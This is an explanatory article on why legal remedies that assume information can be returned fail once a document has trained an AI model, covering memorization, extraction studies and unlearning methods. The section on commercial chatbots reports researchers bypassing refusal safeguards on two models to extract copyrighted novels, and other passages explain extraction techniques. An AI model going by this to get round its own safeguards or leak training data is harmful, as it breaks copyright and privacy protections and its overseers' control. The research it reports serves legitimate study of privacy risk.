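# Legal remedies that assume information can be retrieved, and AI models that cannot return it

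## What do these remedies assume about information, and where does a trained model break the assumption?

A recall remedy requires whoever holds information to return it, delete it or withdraw it from circulation. Courts and regulators used such remedies on paper files and then on databases. The remedies have become harder to apply since people began putting documents into chatbots, because the companies that run the chatbots may use those documents to train their next AI model. A trained model contains no separate copy of a document that anyone could return.

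Clawback is a remedy in United States civil litigation. Before trial, in a stage called discovery, each side must hand over ("produce") relevant documents. The other side has no right to documents that are privileged, such as confidential advice from a lawyer. If a party produces a privileged document by mistake, it can demand the document back, and *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* requires the recipient to return, lock away or destroy it and every copy.

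A protective order covers documents that the other side may see but should not pass on. The judge limits who may read them and for what purpose, and many such orders include a return-or-destroy clause that takes effect when the case ends.

Sealing closes a court record to the public. Filings are normally open to anyone, so strangers may have read and copied a document before a court seals it.

Outside the courtroom, *Article 17 Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')* of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also lets people require an organisation to erase personal data about them without undue delay if one of several grounds applies. The Irish regulator's guide, *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, includes cases where the organisation no longer needs the data or processed them unlawfully.

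All four remedies rest on the retrieval assumption, which is that information exists in separate copies that somebody can find, count, and return or destroy. A law firm's note, *Machine Unlearning*, connects this idea to restitution, the old principle of putting things back as they were. For example, a thief gives back the goods and a trespasser leaves the land. Information never fitted that principle perfectly, because a lawyer who has read a document cannot unread it. The law has dealt with this by adding other duties to the duty to return the document.

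An example shows how those duties differ. A customer sues a company that makes boilers. In discovery, the company produces a confidential memo without noticing that it is privileged. In the memo, the company's lawyer estimates what the case is worth and names the engineer responsible for a design fault. A lawyer for the customer uploads the file to a consumer chatbot and asks for a summary.

A remedy can do four things for the company:

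- It can get the memo back, or have the other side destroy it. This is the recall proper.
- It can forbid the other side to use the memo, for instance to question the engineer. Such a use bar binds people whether or not anyone can return the information.
- It can cancel the legal effect of the mistake. Handing over a privileged document can waive the privilege, and a court can declare that this production waived nothing.
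- It can compensate the company in money.

Of the four remedies, only the recall assumes that the information can be retrieved. If a copy of the memo lies forgotten on some server, the use bar still binds the lawyer and the privilege still stands. But enforcing the use bar depends on someone noticing a breach, and a claim for money usually requires proof of harm, which is hard to provide when nobody knows where the memo went.

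### What training does to a document

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model consists of some code and a very long list of numbers, called weights. The code combines the weights with the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six models, published along with their training materials. The largest has 375 billion weights, which take up 758 gigabytes, or about two bytes per weight.

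Training is the process that sets the weights. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company behind ChatGPT illustrates it with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training the model's guesses at the next word are close to random. The training software compares each guess with the word that really came next and works out, for every weight, which small change would have made that word more likely. Then it makes the change. In its simplest form the step is

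new weights = old weights − η × g

where η is a small step size and g, the gradient, gives for every weight the rate at which the prediction error rises as that weight rises. The software averages g over a batch of many texts, takes the step, and goes on to the next batch.

Suppose the memo is in one of those batches. Its sentence about the value of the case changes a great many weights by a tiny amount each, and the same step combines those changes with the changes from every other text in the batch. No weight stands for the memo, and nothing in the finished weights shows which change came from which text. A developer could not subtract the memo's share afterwards, because every later step started from weights that the memo had already changed and would have come out slightly differently without it. A log of all the steps would not solve this, and each entry would need a number for every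 weight in the model.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that deleting information from a model is unlike deleting it from a database, which has an entry to find and remove. The sure way to delete a document from a model is to take it out of the training data and train a new model from the beginning, which discards all the earlier training. Researchers have tried to find methods that need less computation, called unlearning. The law firm's note borrows a comparison from the trade press, in which erasing a record from a database is like picking carrots out of a salad, while erasing it from a language model is more like getting a whole strawberry back out of a smoothie.

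Some training data can be recovered from a trained model. OpenAI states that its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on", which is true in the sense that they do not keep separate files. The weights are also far too small to be an archive of everything. The K2-Horizon training data take up 21.6 terabytes, about 28 times the space of the largest model's weights. But Bogen and colleagues point out that models memorize a portion of their training data exactly or nearly so, meaning that the weights encode specific data in a way that lets somebody recover part of it. A company that wants its memo back may therefore find that the model has no copy to return but might still reproduce a passage.

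### The memo in five places

Uploading the memo does not train the model. Simon Willison, a software developer, explained on his weblog in 2024 that the model file does not change while people use it, and that every server runs the same file. The upload alone therefore does not let other users extract the memo from the model. Willison added that there is still reason to worry, because many providers' terms let them use customers' material to improve their models later. The memo would have to go through several separate steps to be used this way, and someone can stop each step before it happens.

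Submitted information can sit in five places: prompts and logs, training datasets, weights, models derived from those weights, and outputs that people have kept.

The upload puts the memo on the provider's servers, together with the lawyer's question and the chatbot's reply. These are ordinary stored records, so the assumption that information can be retrieved mostly holds for them. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a chat that the user deletes disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. But OpenAI may keep a chat longer for security or legal reasons, and the 30-day limit does not apply to a chat that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. A file that the user saved separately also remains after the chat is deleted, so the lawyer may have to delete the memo as well as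 the chat.

Google's rules have a larger gap. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, because it has disconnected them from the account. The reviewed copy of the boiler company's information still exists in full, but the lawyer who uploaded it can no longer reach it. Courts can also prevent deletion. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats, including ones that users had deleted, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models.

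**Training datasets.** A developer may select stored chats for training. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of six US companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. The training data may include uploaded files. Policies make some exceptions. For example, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI excludes temporary chats, chats of users who have opted out, and, by default, everything from its business products. But a user who has opted out may still make the whole conversation available for training by clicking "thumbs up" on the summary of the memo.

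Only the person who uploaded the memo can use these switches. The boiler company has no account to log in to, so it must go through the other side or the court.

A developer with permission to train on a chat may not select it, and OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its datasets before training. Such a filter might remove the engineer's name but leave the lawyer's estimate. If the memo is selected, it is still text in a dataset that the developer can search. These datasets are vast, and OpenAI's contain trillions of tokens, according to its *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. Bogen and colleagues note that developers can treat a dataset, unlike a model, as a database. If the developer removes the memo before the training run begins, it cannot affect the weights.

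**Weights.** Recall stops working in the ordinary way once a training run starts on a dataset that still includes the memo. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in *How long do you store my data?* that if a user deletes a chat, the company will not use it to train future models, but the chat remains part of runs already in progress and of models that have finished training. Switching off the training setting has the same limit, according to *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*.

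How long the company has to act depends on the developer. Cursor, which sells an AI tool for programmers, is at the fast end. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor uses its customers' reactions to adjust all the model's weights and releases a new version as often as every five hours. A court would rarely hear a motion in that time. But Cursor's system learns from whether users kept or rejected the model's work, so a document in a prompt would probably shape the weights less directly than a document in a training text.

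**Models derived from those weights.** Developers seldom start from nothing. Fine-tuning takes a model that already exists and continues its training, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of texts. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a 2025 study of published models, counts a model as derived if it takes over another model's weights and then adds training, merges them with others, or stores them with less precision to save space (quantization). Using the same code or design is not enough. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) puts the relation as a formula, which in simplified form is

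child's weights = FT(parent's weights, new data)

where FT stands for fine-tuning. The memo does not have to be among the new data. If it influenced the parent's weights, the child starts from that influence, and further training may weaken it without anyone being able to say by how much.

Such descendants can belong to other companies. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI (Cursor Research Team, *Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Cursor could do this because Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, meaning that its weights are published and anyone may hold a copy. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and traces family trees that run through many generations of fine-tuning. If the memo went into a model whose developer keeps the weights private, its descendants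 normally stay within that company, and one order can reach them all. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody has a list of who holds them.

**Outputs that people have kept.** The chatbot produces its summary of the memo seconds after the upload, whether or not a model is ever trained on the memo. The lawyer may paste the summary into a draft brief, mail it to the client or save it in the case file. If a model is later trained on the memo and memorizes part of it, a stranger's question might also bring up a passage. Saved copies of either output are ordinary documents, and a recall remedy can reach them if somebody knows who has them. Blocking the model from giving such answers in future doesn't remove the copies already saved.

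Outputs can also spread further than the user intended. King and colleagues report that OpenAI let search engines index chats that users had shared, then dropped the feature after public criticism. They found that Amazon also posted shared chats for search engines, with the user's name removed. If the other side's lawyer had shared the summary that way, anyone could have found what the memo said, and the page would not have shown the lawyer's name, which led back to the leak.

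## How much of its training data can be got back out of a model?

Suppose a developer has trained a model on the boiler company's memo, and the company wants to know whether anyone could get the words back. The model has memorized a passage if the passage is stored in its weights, and someone extracts the passage by prompting the model to reproduce it word for word or nearly so. Extracting a long passage proves that the model memorized it, since the words have nowhere else to come from. Failing to extract it is much weaker evidence that the model did not memorize it, because some memorized text cannot be extracted, as Cooper (2026) points out in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*.

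### The standard test

Researchers usually measure extraction with text they know was in the training data. They take a passage of 100 tokens, give the model the first 50 as a prompt, and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Fifty tokens are about 37 English words.

The matching text has to be long to rule out coincidence. A model trained on a lot of English can produce "two cups on the table" without having memorized any particular book, so a five-word match like that is weak evidence. Each additional word multiplies the number of possible sentences, and by about 37 words chance is no longer a reasonable explanation. The prompt also must not contain the text being tested, because a chatbot that repeats a sentence on request has only followed an instruction.

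The simplest form of the test uses greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the model's most likely next token. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, showed that this can miss text the model is able to reproduce. In one example, a model with 12 billion weights ranked the correct token first for 36 steps and then second, so greedy decoding took the wrong token and the rest of the text drifted away from the original. In chatbots, the software usually picks at random among the likely tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. With that method, the same model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage, so someone would need about six attempts on average to get it.

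The probability comes from multiplying one number per token:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token when all the earlier tokens are correct. The product shrinks quickly with length. A model that assigns 90% to every correct token has only a 0.5% chance of producing all 50. A researcher who can see the model's probabilities can get all the factors by running the known text through the model once, without generating any samples.

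If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% after a hundred attempts and 63% after a thousand. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 attempts. Few people would type the same prompt that many times, but a short program could send it that often.

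A thousand attempts also produce a thousand answers, and the formula does not account for whether anyone can tell which one is right. Hayes and colleagues note that an attacker can check a phone number or credit card number by other means. But an attacker seeking the lawyer's estimate in the memo would have many plausible sums of money and no way to pick the real one.

Hayes and colleagues ran the calculation on 10,000 emails from Enron, the American energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse. They used Pythia, a family of open research models. For the version with 2.8 billion weights, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails, and unlimited attempts raised the share to 9%. For the version with 12 billion weights, the figures were 3.1% and 16%. More attempts could not raise the share further because the software chose only among the 40 most likely tokens at each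 step, so p was zero for any email that required a token outside those 40.

As a check, the team made the same calculation for 10,000 emails that were not in the training data. After 500,000 attempts, 0.3% of those emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. Repeated attempts alone therefore explain very little of the result. Company emails resemble legal memos more than novels do, but Enron's emails have been public for many years, and some may appear in the training data more than once.

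### Books in published models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied the probabilistic test to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. They started a new 100-token window every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby* alone. They counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it, which requires an average probability of about 87% for each correct token.

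Controls showed that this threshold is strict. The team also tested Meta's Llama models on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, which appear in many other places, no passage met the threshold. In one 2025 novel, the most likely passage had odds of about one in 10 quadrillion.

The amount of text that can be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, varies widely by book. Meta trained it on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. The team could extract about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from that collection. Yet the model had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, and extracted passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. For most of the 200 books, coverage was below 2%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its training data,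 it was under 0.4% in every model.

The team then gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", and the model produced a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page *Harry Potter* novel. The software intervened only to insert the next chapter heading whenever the model was about to stop at the end of a chapter. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the copy scored 0.992. It is disputed whether the weights are therefore a copy of the book under copyright law.

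The share of a book that can be extracted can vary widely between models of similar size. Extracted passages covered 49% of *The Alchemist* for Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Nobody outside Alibaba and DeepSeek knows exactly what their models were trained on, so some of the gap may come from the data. Newer Llama models also generally memorized more of particular books than older ones in the same size class, with Llama 3 above Llama 2 and Llama 2 above Llama 1.

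### Commercial chatbots

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters, but companies that sell access to a chatbot add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such products in August and September 2025. They gave each model only the opening words of a book, then repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. They first had to bypass the safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but the other two models complied without this step.

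These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the novel recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed from model to model, so the table shows what one run achieved for each model and isn't a ranking. Most of the team's experiments on other books recovered 10% or less, even though the team had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized heavily. The team recovered nothing of a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs.

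The 4% recovered from GPT-4.1 is still about 3,200 words. The model produced no more because it refused to continue after the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues caution that such a refusal does not show that the rest of the book is missing from the weights.

All four products are older than the models on sale at the end of 2026. By late November 2025 Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat app. The percentages may not apply to newer models, which may differ in size, training data and safeguards.

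### Nearly the same words

The tests on open-weight models count only exact matches, so they miss passages that a model reproduces with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. One of Meta's early models had a 14% probability of producing the exact passage, and about a 36% probability of producing either that passage or one of two slightly different versions.

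Near matches are hard to count because there are so many. If up to two tokens in a 50-token passage may differ, and the model knows 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion versions qualify. A stable estimate from sampling can take around 100,000 samples per passage. The team's method instead follows the 20 or so most likely continuations step by step and adds up the probabilities of those that end close enough to the original. The total cannot exceed the true probability, because it leaves out only other near matches.

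Allowing small differences from the original text, instead of requiring an exact match, raised the share of Wikipedia passages that could be extracted from OLMo 2 32B, a fully open model, from 1.42% to 2.57%. For some passages, the probability of extraction rose from zero to over 85%. A model can evidently be very likely to reproduce a passage with small changes yet never reproduce it exactly.

How much a small error in the recovered text matters depends on the document. A paragraph of the memo about the design fault does the same damage with one word altered, but an account number with one wrong digit is useless unless the attacker can try the variants.

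### How much room the weights have

Other research measures how much a model could memorize in total. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random sequences. These have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by storing them, and the researchers could work out how much it had stored from how well it predicted them. As the datasets grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.) *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight with a different set-up, so the figure depends on how it is measured.

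Even the higher estimate leaves little room for each document. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token. A 1,000-token memo's share would be about 2 bits, while storing a random ten-digit account number takes about 33. This calculation is rough because the capacity measurements come from models with at most 20 million weights.

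The average is also a poor guide to any one document, because models memorize some documents much more than others. Llama 3.1 70B memorized a lot of *Harry Potter* and very little of *Sandman Slim*.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on very small datasets of ordinary text could reproduce all of it, but that the share fell as the dataset grew. With large enough datasets, the models completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen, so the remaining successes were text they could have predicted without seeing it in training. The team had removed every duplicate before training, and commercial training data are rarely free of duplicates.

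### One memo, seen once or a few times

Famous books are a poor proxy for the memo. A novel like *Harry Potter* appears online in many copies, excerpts and quotations, while the memo may appear in the training data once. Researchers can also try thousands of passages from a book, but only a handful from a two-page memo. Obscure books are the closest comparison, and researchers extracted almost nothing from most of them.

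In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the company's question. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, and inserted book passages, invented biographies, chats and test questions into that text. They randomly assigned each item to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed any matching text that was already there. They could therefore trace differences in memorization to the number of copies.

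Repetition mattered most. With 16 copies of a biography in its training data, the 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller corpus could almost always fill in a missing detail if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage made the text measurably more predictable to that model, but a difference in word-for-word reproduction appeared only at 16. For passages that appeared once in the training data, a test of whether the model had trained on them did little better than guessing.

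The models trained on the smaller corpus answered questions from three of the inserted test sets more accurately when a question had appeared once in the training data than when it had not appeared at all. These questions were short and had definite answers. A model might similarly retain a fact from the memo, such as the engineer's name, even if it can't reproduce any of the memo's sentences.

Wei and colleagues inserted passages from well-known and little-known old books into training data, with the same number of copies of each. The smaller model memorized both about equally, and the larger one memorized the well-known books only slightly more. This suggests that models memorize famous novels mainly because the training data contains so many copies of them, and that a memo copied as often would be at similar risk.

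**Size of the model and the corpus.** In *Hubble*, the larger model memorized text after fewer repetitions, while training on more text weakened memorization of the same inserted items. A commercial model has far more weights than the *Hubble* models and has trained on far more text, so the two effects work against each other. If only frequency relative to the corpus mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in 15 trillion. The commercial model's greater size would lower that number, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

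Items that appeared only in the first quarter of training had become harder to extract by the end. Items that appeared in the last quarter were easier to extract than items spread over the whole run. The company would therefore face a greater risk if the memo appeared late in training.

**Rewording.** Developers often delete duplicate documents from their data, which helps, but the usual methods look for identical or very similar text. Wei and colleagues also trained models on many differently worded versions of each biography, and those models still output the personal details. With many repetitions, the larger of these models did better than a model trained on exact copies at answering questions that gave only a person's name. If the boiler case produces several summaries of the memo and they all reach a training set, a model may learn the memo's contents from them together, even though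 no sentence appears twice.

**Distinctive strings.** The 37-word rule exists because ordinary phrases turn up by chance, so it does not suit account numbers, passwords and email addresses, which are short but distinctive. The chance of guessing ten random digits is one in 10 billion, so a model that produces the right number when the prompt did not contain it has almost certainly memorized it. Hayes and colleagues tested phone numbers that appeared several times in the training data and found that the extraction rate rose with the number of repetitions. Wei and colleagues found that models memorize different kinds of personal detail to different degrees, so a model may memorize one fact from a document but not another from the same page.

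Extraction also depends on what the attacker already knows. In the biography experiments, success fell sharply when the prompt contained only the person's name. The people best placed to extract the memo are therefore those who already have most of it, and they have the least to gain. But if a court publishes the memo with some lines blacked out, readers could use the visible text to prompt the model for the hidden lines.

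### Fine-tuning on a small dataset

Memorization seems more likely if someone fine-tunes a model on a small collection, as a law firm might do with its own case files. The memo would then be one of a few thousand documents that the model trains on last, probably several times each. Morris and colleagues' results with small datasets and the results for late insertions in *Hubble* both suggest heavy memorization under such conditions. This evidence is indirect, though, because Morris and colleagues trained their models from scratch, and Wei and colleagues note that memorization works differently in fine-tuning.

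Fine-tuning can also bring out text that a model memorized in earlier training. Cooper describes work in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on other data and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles. The paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that fine-tuned models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book, but Cooper argues that the measurement is invalid.

The paper's figure counts any run of five matching words and pools the matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, so a capable model could rebuild some phrases from the names and events in the summary. In 24 of the 243 results, the paper reports that the model had memorized 20–51% of a book, although no single answer contained a matching passage longer than 20 words. Models fine-tuned on artificial stories, which the paper used as a comparison, scored lower, but one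 still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest passages, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction.

The criticism matters outside copyright, because people preparing lawsuits have asked Cooper about using the paper as evidence. The boiler company could make the same mistake. If its expert prompts a model with a summary of the memo and gets back a few familiar phrases, the other side will say the phrases came from the prompt. The expert needs a negative control, meaning the same procedure applied to a text the model cannot have trained on. A similar memo that never left the company's files would work, as long as the expert tests a copy of the model on a private machine.

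### When nothing comes out

If the expert finds nothing, the company still can't conclude that the memo had no effect on the weights, because how much text can be extracted depends heavily on the prompt. Cooper and colleagues extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% from the same weights with 800-token prompts.

The result also depends on the direction of the question. In the *Hubble* chats, each speaker had a username and a described personality. When Wei and colleagues gave the 8-billion-weight model a username and asked it to choose the right personality from ten, it did about as well as guessing. When they gave it a personality and asked for the username, it was right up to 34% of the time for chats that had appeared 64 times. The researchers treat all such tests as lower bounds on what a model has memorized.

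With a commercial chatbot, the expert usually cannot see the probabilities and can only count failures. Suppose 1,000 attempts with one prompt all fail. By the formula above, a passage with p = 0.3% would not appear in any of them about 5% of the time, so the expert can be fairly confident only that p is below about 0.3%. That result covers one prompt, one passage and one version of the product, while a service with millions of users receives many prompts.

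The standard way to test a commercial chatbot also requires typing part of the memo into it, so each attempt sends the provider another piece of the document the company wants back.

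## Can a trained model be made to forget?

Suppose the boiler company's expert extracts a passage of the memo from the developer's model, and the developer offers to make the model forget it. The developer could mean removal, which eliminates the memo's influence on the weights, or suppression, which stops the model or the software around it from outputting the memo, even if the weights still hold it. Researchers call both unlearning, and Bogen and colleagues argue that people who treat them as interchangeable misjudge what unlearning can do for legal compliance.

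Early unlearning research responded to the right to erasure. It aimed to undo the influence of one person's data on models that sort inputs into a fixed list of categories, such as dog or cat. Chatbots can output almost any text, so developers later also wanted ways to keep particular content out of a chatbot's answers, and they called those methods unlearning too.

### Why neither one guarantees compliance

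Suppression leaves the information in the weights, so it would probably not satisfy a law or order that requires a developer to remove training data from a model. Removal would satisfy it, but doesn't stop the model from producing similar text. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number. A developer can delete every document that contains the number and train a new model, but the new model has still learned what phone numbers look like and may generate that one.

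Whether a person needs removal or suppression depends on the complaint. Someone who objects that a company trained on their data without consent may have no further complaint once the data are out of the training set. Someone who fears disclosure cares about what the model outputs. The EU's highest court ordered suppression in a 2019 ruling, cited by Bogen and colleagues, that told Google to keep certain links out of its search results in member states without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying information. The boiler company has both complaints, since it wants the memo destroyed and wants nobody to read it.

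Neither method controls what people do with an answer. A reply about how a valve usually fails may look harmless but still let a lawyer who remembers the rest of the memo work out the missing part. Bogen and colleagues expect no great technical improvement soon. They suggest that judges and regulators ask for reasonable best efforts and examine the steps a developer took, without demanding a perfect result.

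### Training again without the memo

The surest method of removal is retraining, in which the developer deletes every copy of the memo from the training dataset and trains a new model from scratch.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, a computer science paper that shares only its title with the law firm's note, turned this into a definition. Training involves chance, because the software shuffles the texts into random batches, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. The definition therefore compares the probabilities of all possible results:

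(train with the memo, then unlearn it) must give the same distribution of models as (train without the memo)

A model meets the definition if it could just as easily have come from a training run that never included the memo. Retraining without the memo automatically meets the definition but isn't required.

Researchers often call retraining the gold standard. Bogen and colleagues put the phrase in quotation marks, partly because the developer has to decide what counts as the memo. The file itself clearly does, but it is harder to decide about an email that quotes two paragraphs of it, or a summary that the other side's lawyer saved in another chat. Deleting too little leaves the memo's contents in the data, while deleting everything about boiler faults also removes knowledge that nobody asked the developer to remove.

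Cost is the other obstacle. A developer could reduce it by retraining once for many requests, but legal deadlines limit how long it can wait to collect them. California, for example, gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, extendable to 90. Retraining also leaves the old weights in place until the developer deletes them, and it doesn't change any models derived from them.

### Training in shards

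Bourtoule and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed for retraining by planning for it in advance. In their method, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), the developer splits the training data at random into equal parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange of information between the models. The software answers a question by combining the answers of all the models, for example by majority vote. If the memo is in shard 7, it has influenced only model 7, so the developer needs to retrain only that model.

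Dividing each shard into slices saves some more work. The developer feeds the slices to the shard's model in stages and stores a copy of the weights before each new stage. If the memo arrived in stage 30, retraining can start from the copy stored just before that stage. For a single request, this makes retraining at most about 1.5 times faster on average, and the saved copies take up storage space.

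The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. With S shards, one random request misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, and k requests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)ᵏ. The expected number of shards that need retraining is therefore

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ)

With 20 shards, one request affects one shard and ten requests affect about 8. Thirty requests handled together affect about 16, so the developer repeats almost 80% of the training. Handling them one by one would take 30 shard trainings, as much work as one and a half full runs. A batch of sixty requests affects about 19 shards, which fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding stops saving time at around three requests per shard.

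If ten documents that quote the memo are scattered at random over 20 shards, removing them takes as much retraining as ten separate requests. A developer can reduce the retraining by putting the data that people are most likely to withdraw into a few small shards. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a version of this for the case of a company whose users live under different privacy laws, and it cut the expected retraining time further. An AI developer could do the same with its users' chats.

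The experiments used 20 shards of 50 slices each. On a dataset of shopping records, SISA handled eight deletion requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The results were much worse on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. SISA handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster than full retraining, and the share of pictures for which the right label was among the model's five best guesses fell by 19 percentage points. Accuracy fell because each model had seen too few examples of each category.

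A general model trained on public data and then fine-tuned in shards lost much less accuracy. With ten shards, accuracy on the first guess fell by about 4 points in an image experiment. A law firm might use this design for its own case files, with one fine-tuned model for each shard. If the memo was in one shard, the firm would repeat the fine-tuning for that shard alone. The design doesn't help if the memo was in the general model's training data, which wasn't sharded.

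Chatbot developers have mostly not used SISA. It works only if the developer chose it before training, and Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can convert a finished model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. It also takes a great deal of computation at that scale. A vote among 20 image classifiers takes little, but a chatbot built that way would have to run 20 language models for every token. Research continues on smaller models. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) presents several SISA variants for removing a whole category of images, which otherwise required retraining the entire classifier.

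### Adjusting the finished weights

Approximate methods start from the trained model and change it a little. The best-known one, gradient ascent, runs the training step backwards. It computes the gradient on the memo and adds it instead of subtracting it:

new weights = old weights + η × g(memo)

Each step makes the model worse at predicting the memo. Nothing in the formula tells it when to stop, and the same weights also serve every other text, so the damage spreads. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, cite a benchmark on which gradient ascent alone destroyed nearly all of the model's performance on material it was supposed to keep. When the developers also trained on that material, the loss was 18%. Most methods therefore minimise a combined quantity

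−(error on the texts to forget) + α × (error on the texts to keep)

where α sets how strongly the second term protects the rest.

Other methods change the first term. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the unwanted text as a bad answer and trains the model to assign it a lower probability. A third approach trains the model on wrong answers or on "I don't know". Representation misdirection (RMU) scrambles the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, whenever it processes the unwanted material.

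Bogen and colleagues classify most of these methods as suppression. They make unwanted output less likely without proving that the weights have lost anything. Certified unlearning does come with a proof. In one version, the developer continues training on the remaining data while adding random noise to the weights. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 works on keeping data out of models, give the usual guarantee as a pair of inequalities. The first is

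Pr(unlearned model is in a set) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model is in that set) + ζ

for every set of possible models, and the second swaps the two sides. If ε and ζ are zero, the result is as good as retraining. If ε is 0.1 and ζ is negligible, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier than it would be after retraining. Nearly all such proofs concern simpler kinds of model, and according to Bogen and colleagues they do not carry over directly to generative AI.

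### Filtering the output

A filter is separate software that checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks the answer if it matches unwanted content. It does not change the model's weights. Some filters compare text with a list, and others are models trained to recognise a topic. A developer can also check the user's prompt or add a hidden instruction to avoid a subject, though Bogen and colleagues call such instructions imprecise.

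The filter must be able to recognise the memo to block it, so the company would have to let the provider keep the memo, or at least some record derived from it, even though the company wants it destroyed. Facebook faced a similar conflict when it asked people to upload intimate pictures of themselves so that its software could find and delete other copies.

A filter that looks for the memo's exact sentences would miss a paraphrase or a translation. A filter that blocks any mention of the engineer would also block harmless questions about other people with the same name. People who run their own copy of an open-weight model can leave out either filter.

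### Testing whether the information is gone

A failed extraction proves as little after unlearning as it did before. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a stricter standard. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If a method has removed the answer (1948), the weights should look no different from those of a model trained in a world where the answer was 1949. In the notation of information theory,

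I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is the amount that either one reveals about the other.

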